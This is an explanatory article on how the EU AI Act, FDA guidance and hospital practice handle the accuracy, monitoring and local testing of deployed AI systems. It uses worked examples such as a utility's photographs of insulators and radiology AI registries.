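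The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines is not high-risk, because other safety systems still work without it. Software that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters and advises a worker is also not high-risk. Software that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, because a bridge could collapse if the software missed one.

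If inspectors look at every photograph and the service only puts the suspicious ones first, the power company's use resembles the maintenance example. If nobody looks at the unflagged photographs, the company's use is closer to the bridge example, because a missed crack could bring down a live wire. The company would also have removed one of the other safeguards that keep maintenance software out of the high-risk class.

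In one example, software that detects anomalies in grid data belongs to the class if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. Another example excludes software that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check. Many real systems fit both descriptions, so the examples do not settle the question. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, before the definition of a safety component changed, and the final version may define the class differently.

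### Accuracy and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. One test before release is therefore not enough, as EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* points out. Providers must also use the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it.

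The Act sets no minimum score. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will make "appropriate" more concrete, but in May 2026 only three were available in draft for public comment. Until the standards are finished, providers have wide discretion over which measure to use. For example, a provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98% on the power company's photographs for a system that never flagged a crack.

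Deployers' duties are closer to the everyday work of running a service. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent, trained people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and tell the provider about relevant problems;
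- suspend use and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

The duty on input data addresses distribution shift most directly. A company that bought drones with a very different camera would have to consider whether the system was still suitable for the new photographs. But the monitoring duty depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions do not require the company to label a sample of unflagged photographs, it could probably comply without measuring how many cracks the service misses. Six months of logs may also be too little, since the British mammography study needed 39 months of follow-up to count missed cancers.

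Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July amendments replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

If the power company became the provider by changing the service's purpose, the cloud company would no longer count as the provider of that system. The power company would then have to monitor the system, even though the cloud company would still update the model remotely. The written agreement should therefore require the cloud company to give the power company notice of every update and time to test it.

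#### Dates and later changes

The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

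The first date was still in place in late November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives that date for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must complete before using a system. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The power company would not need to complete one, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure from this requirement.

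Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule is easy to apply to software that stays the same after it is sold, but a vision service may change several times a year. The Act does not make clear whether retraining the same kind of model on new images counts as a significant design change.

The amendments moved machinery, including factory equipment, into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The machinery rules are to set equivalent requirements instead.

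### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use, which it judges mainly from how the manufacturer describes and sells the product. A general vision service is not a medical device merely because someone could send it an X-ray. A firm that sells an X-ray reader built on that service is the manufacturer of a device and is responsible for the whole product, including the parts other companies supply. The FDA does not regulate medical practice, so a doctor who shows an X-ray to a general chatbot is largely outside its authority.

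A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The AI Act similarly lets providers of systems that continue to learn have planned changes assessed in advance.

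Such a plan is of little use to a manufacturer whose supplier replaces the model without warning. The manufacturer must be able to test the new version before it processes any patient's image, which requires either a fixed version or a reliable notice period.

The FDA has been less definite about measuring accuracy in use. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended plans for monitoring performance, but FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice and detect "performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Comments were due by 1 December. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists topics including performance measures, monitoring methods and review of results by human experts.

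The FDA issued its *Request For Public Comment* as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance, so it gives manufacturers no new duties. Its questions are basic, which suggests that the agency had not settled on a method, even though an advisory committee had discussed the subject in November 2024.

Outside medicine, the main American reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. It calls for organisations to monitor deployed systems and to plan how they will respond to incidents and how they will withdraw a system. The framework is voluntary and sets no accuracy limits or sample sizes.

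### How often hospitals and manufacturers test

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that belonged to a larger group, were more likely to test.

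These figures probably overstate how carefully the hospitals tested their models, because the hospitals reported on themselves and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful trial to a quick look at a few cases. Most of the models came with the hospitals' record-keeping software and did not read images, so the rate for radiology could be higher or lower.

Public evidence from manufacturers is limited too. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 did not report a test at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have run such tests anyway, but a hospital that has only the summary cannot know that. Devices authorised since 2020 may have better evidence.

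Gaps in British police forces' audits of their face searches show that rules alone do not guarantee that anyone checks. Labelling a sample takes time away from other work, and nobody notices immediately if it is not done.

### Who should do the testing

Researchers disagree about whether each user should test a system or leave most of the testing to a central laboratory. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that good results at other hospitals cannot establish that a model will work at a new one, or keep working there. They therefore recommend that hospitals test models on their own patients before use and repeatedly afterwards.

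Two cases provide good evidence for this view. The kidney model in Toronto failed its silent trial mainly because of the hospital's image format, a factor that a central laboratory could easily have eliminated by standardising the images. Essex Police's face recognition also did much worse in the street than in the laboratory, although the setting may not be the only reason.

The objection to such testing is that small users lack the data or expertise to do it. A small utility that takes 1,000 photographs a month would need seven months to collect the roughly 6,950 needed for a reasonably precise test of sensitivity. By then, the provider might have changed the model. A small hospital has the same problem with rare diseases, and may not employ anyone who knows how to design the test.

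In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed shared laboratories that would test models on data from many institutions and publish the results, so that each hospital would not have to repeat the same work. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both papers, and the two proposals are compatible if a shared laboratory tests a model first and each hospital then runs a smaller test of its own.

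For example, if ten small utilities each label about 700 photographs, they can together collect 139 examples of cracked insulators in three weeks. The pooled result would be precise, but it could hide a failure at one utility. If the service finds 93% of the cracks at nine utilities and 60% at the tenth, the average is still 90%.

Each utility would have about 14 cracked insulators of its own, which is too few to measure sensitivity but enough to notice a disaster. Suppose it raises an alarm if the service finds fewer than 11 of the 14:

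| True sensitivity at the utility | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 60% | 88% |

A small local test can therefore catch a wrong file format or an unsuitable camera, but it will usually miss a moderate loss of accuracy. Detecting such a loss would require more labels, or results pooled over several months in which the model stayed the same.

Radiologists have begun to build this kind of shared system. In 2024 the American College of Radiology started ARCH-AI, a voluntary programme that recognises departments that keep an inventory of their AI, review products before use and monitor them afterwards. The college's Assess-AI registry collects the software's results together with information from radiologists' reports, so that a hospital can compare its figures with those of others. Radiologists write the reports anyway, so hospitals can be warned that something has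 changed with little extra work. But the reports are not an independent reference standard, because if the software missed a tumour and a radiologist who had seen its answer missed it too, the registry would record agreement.
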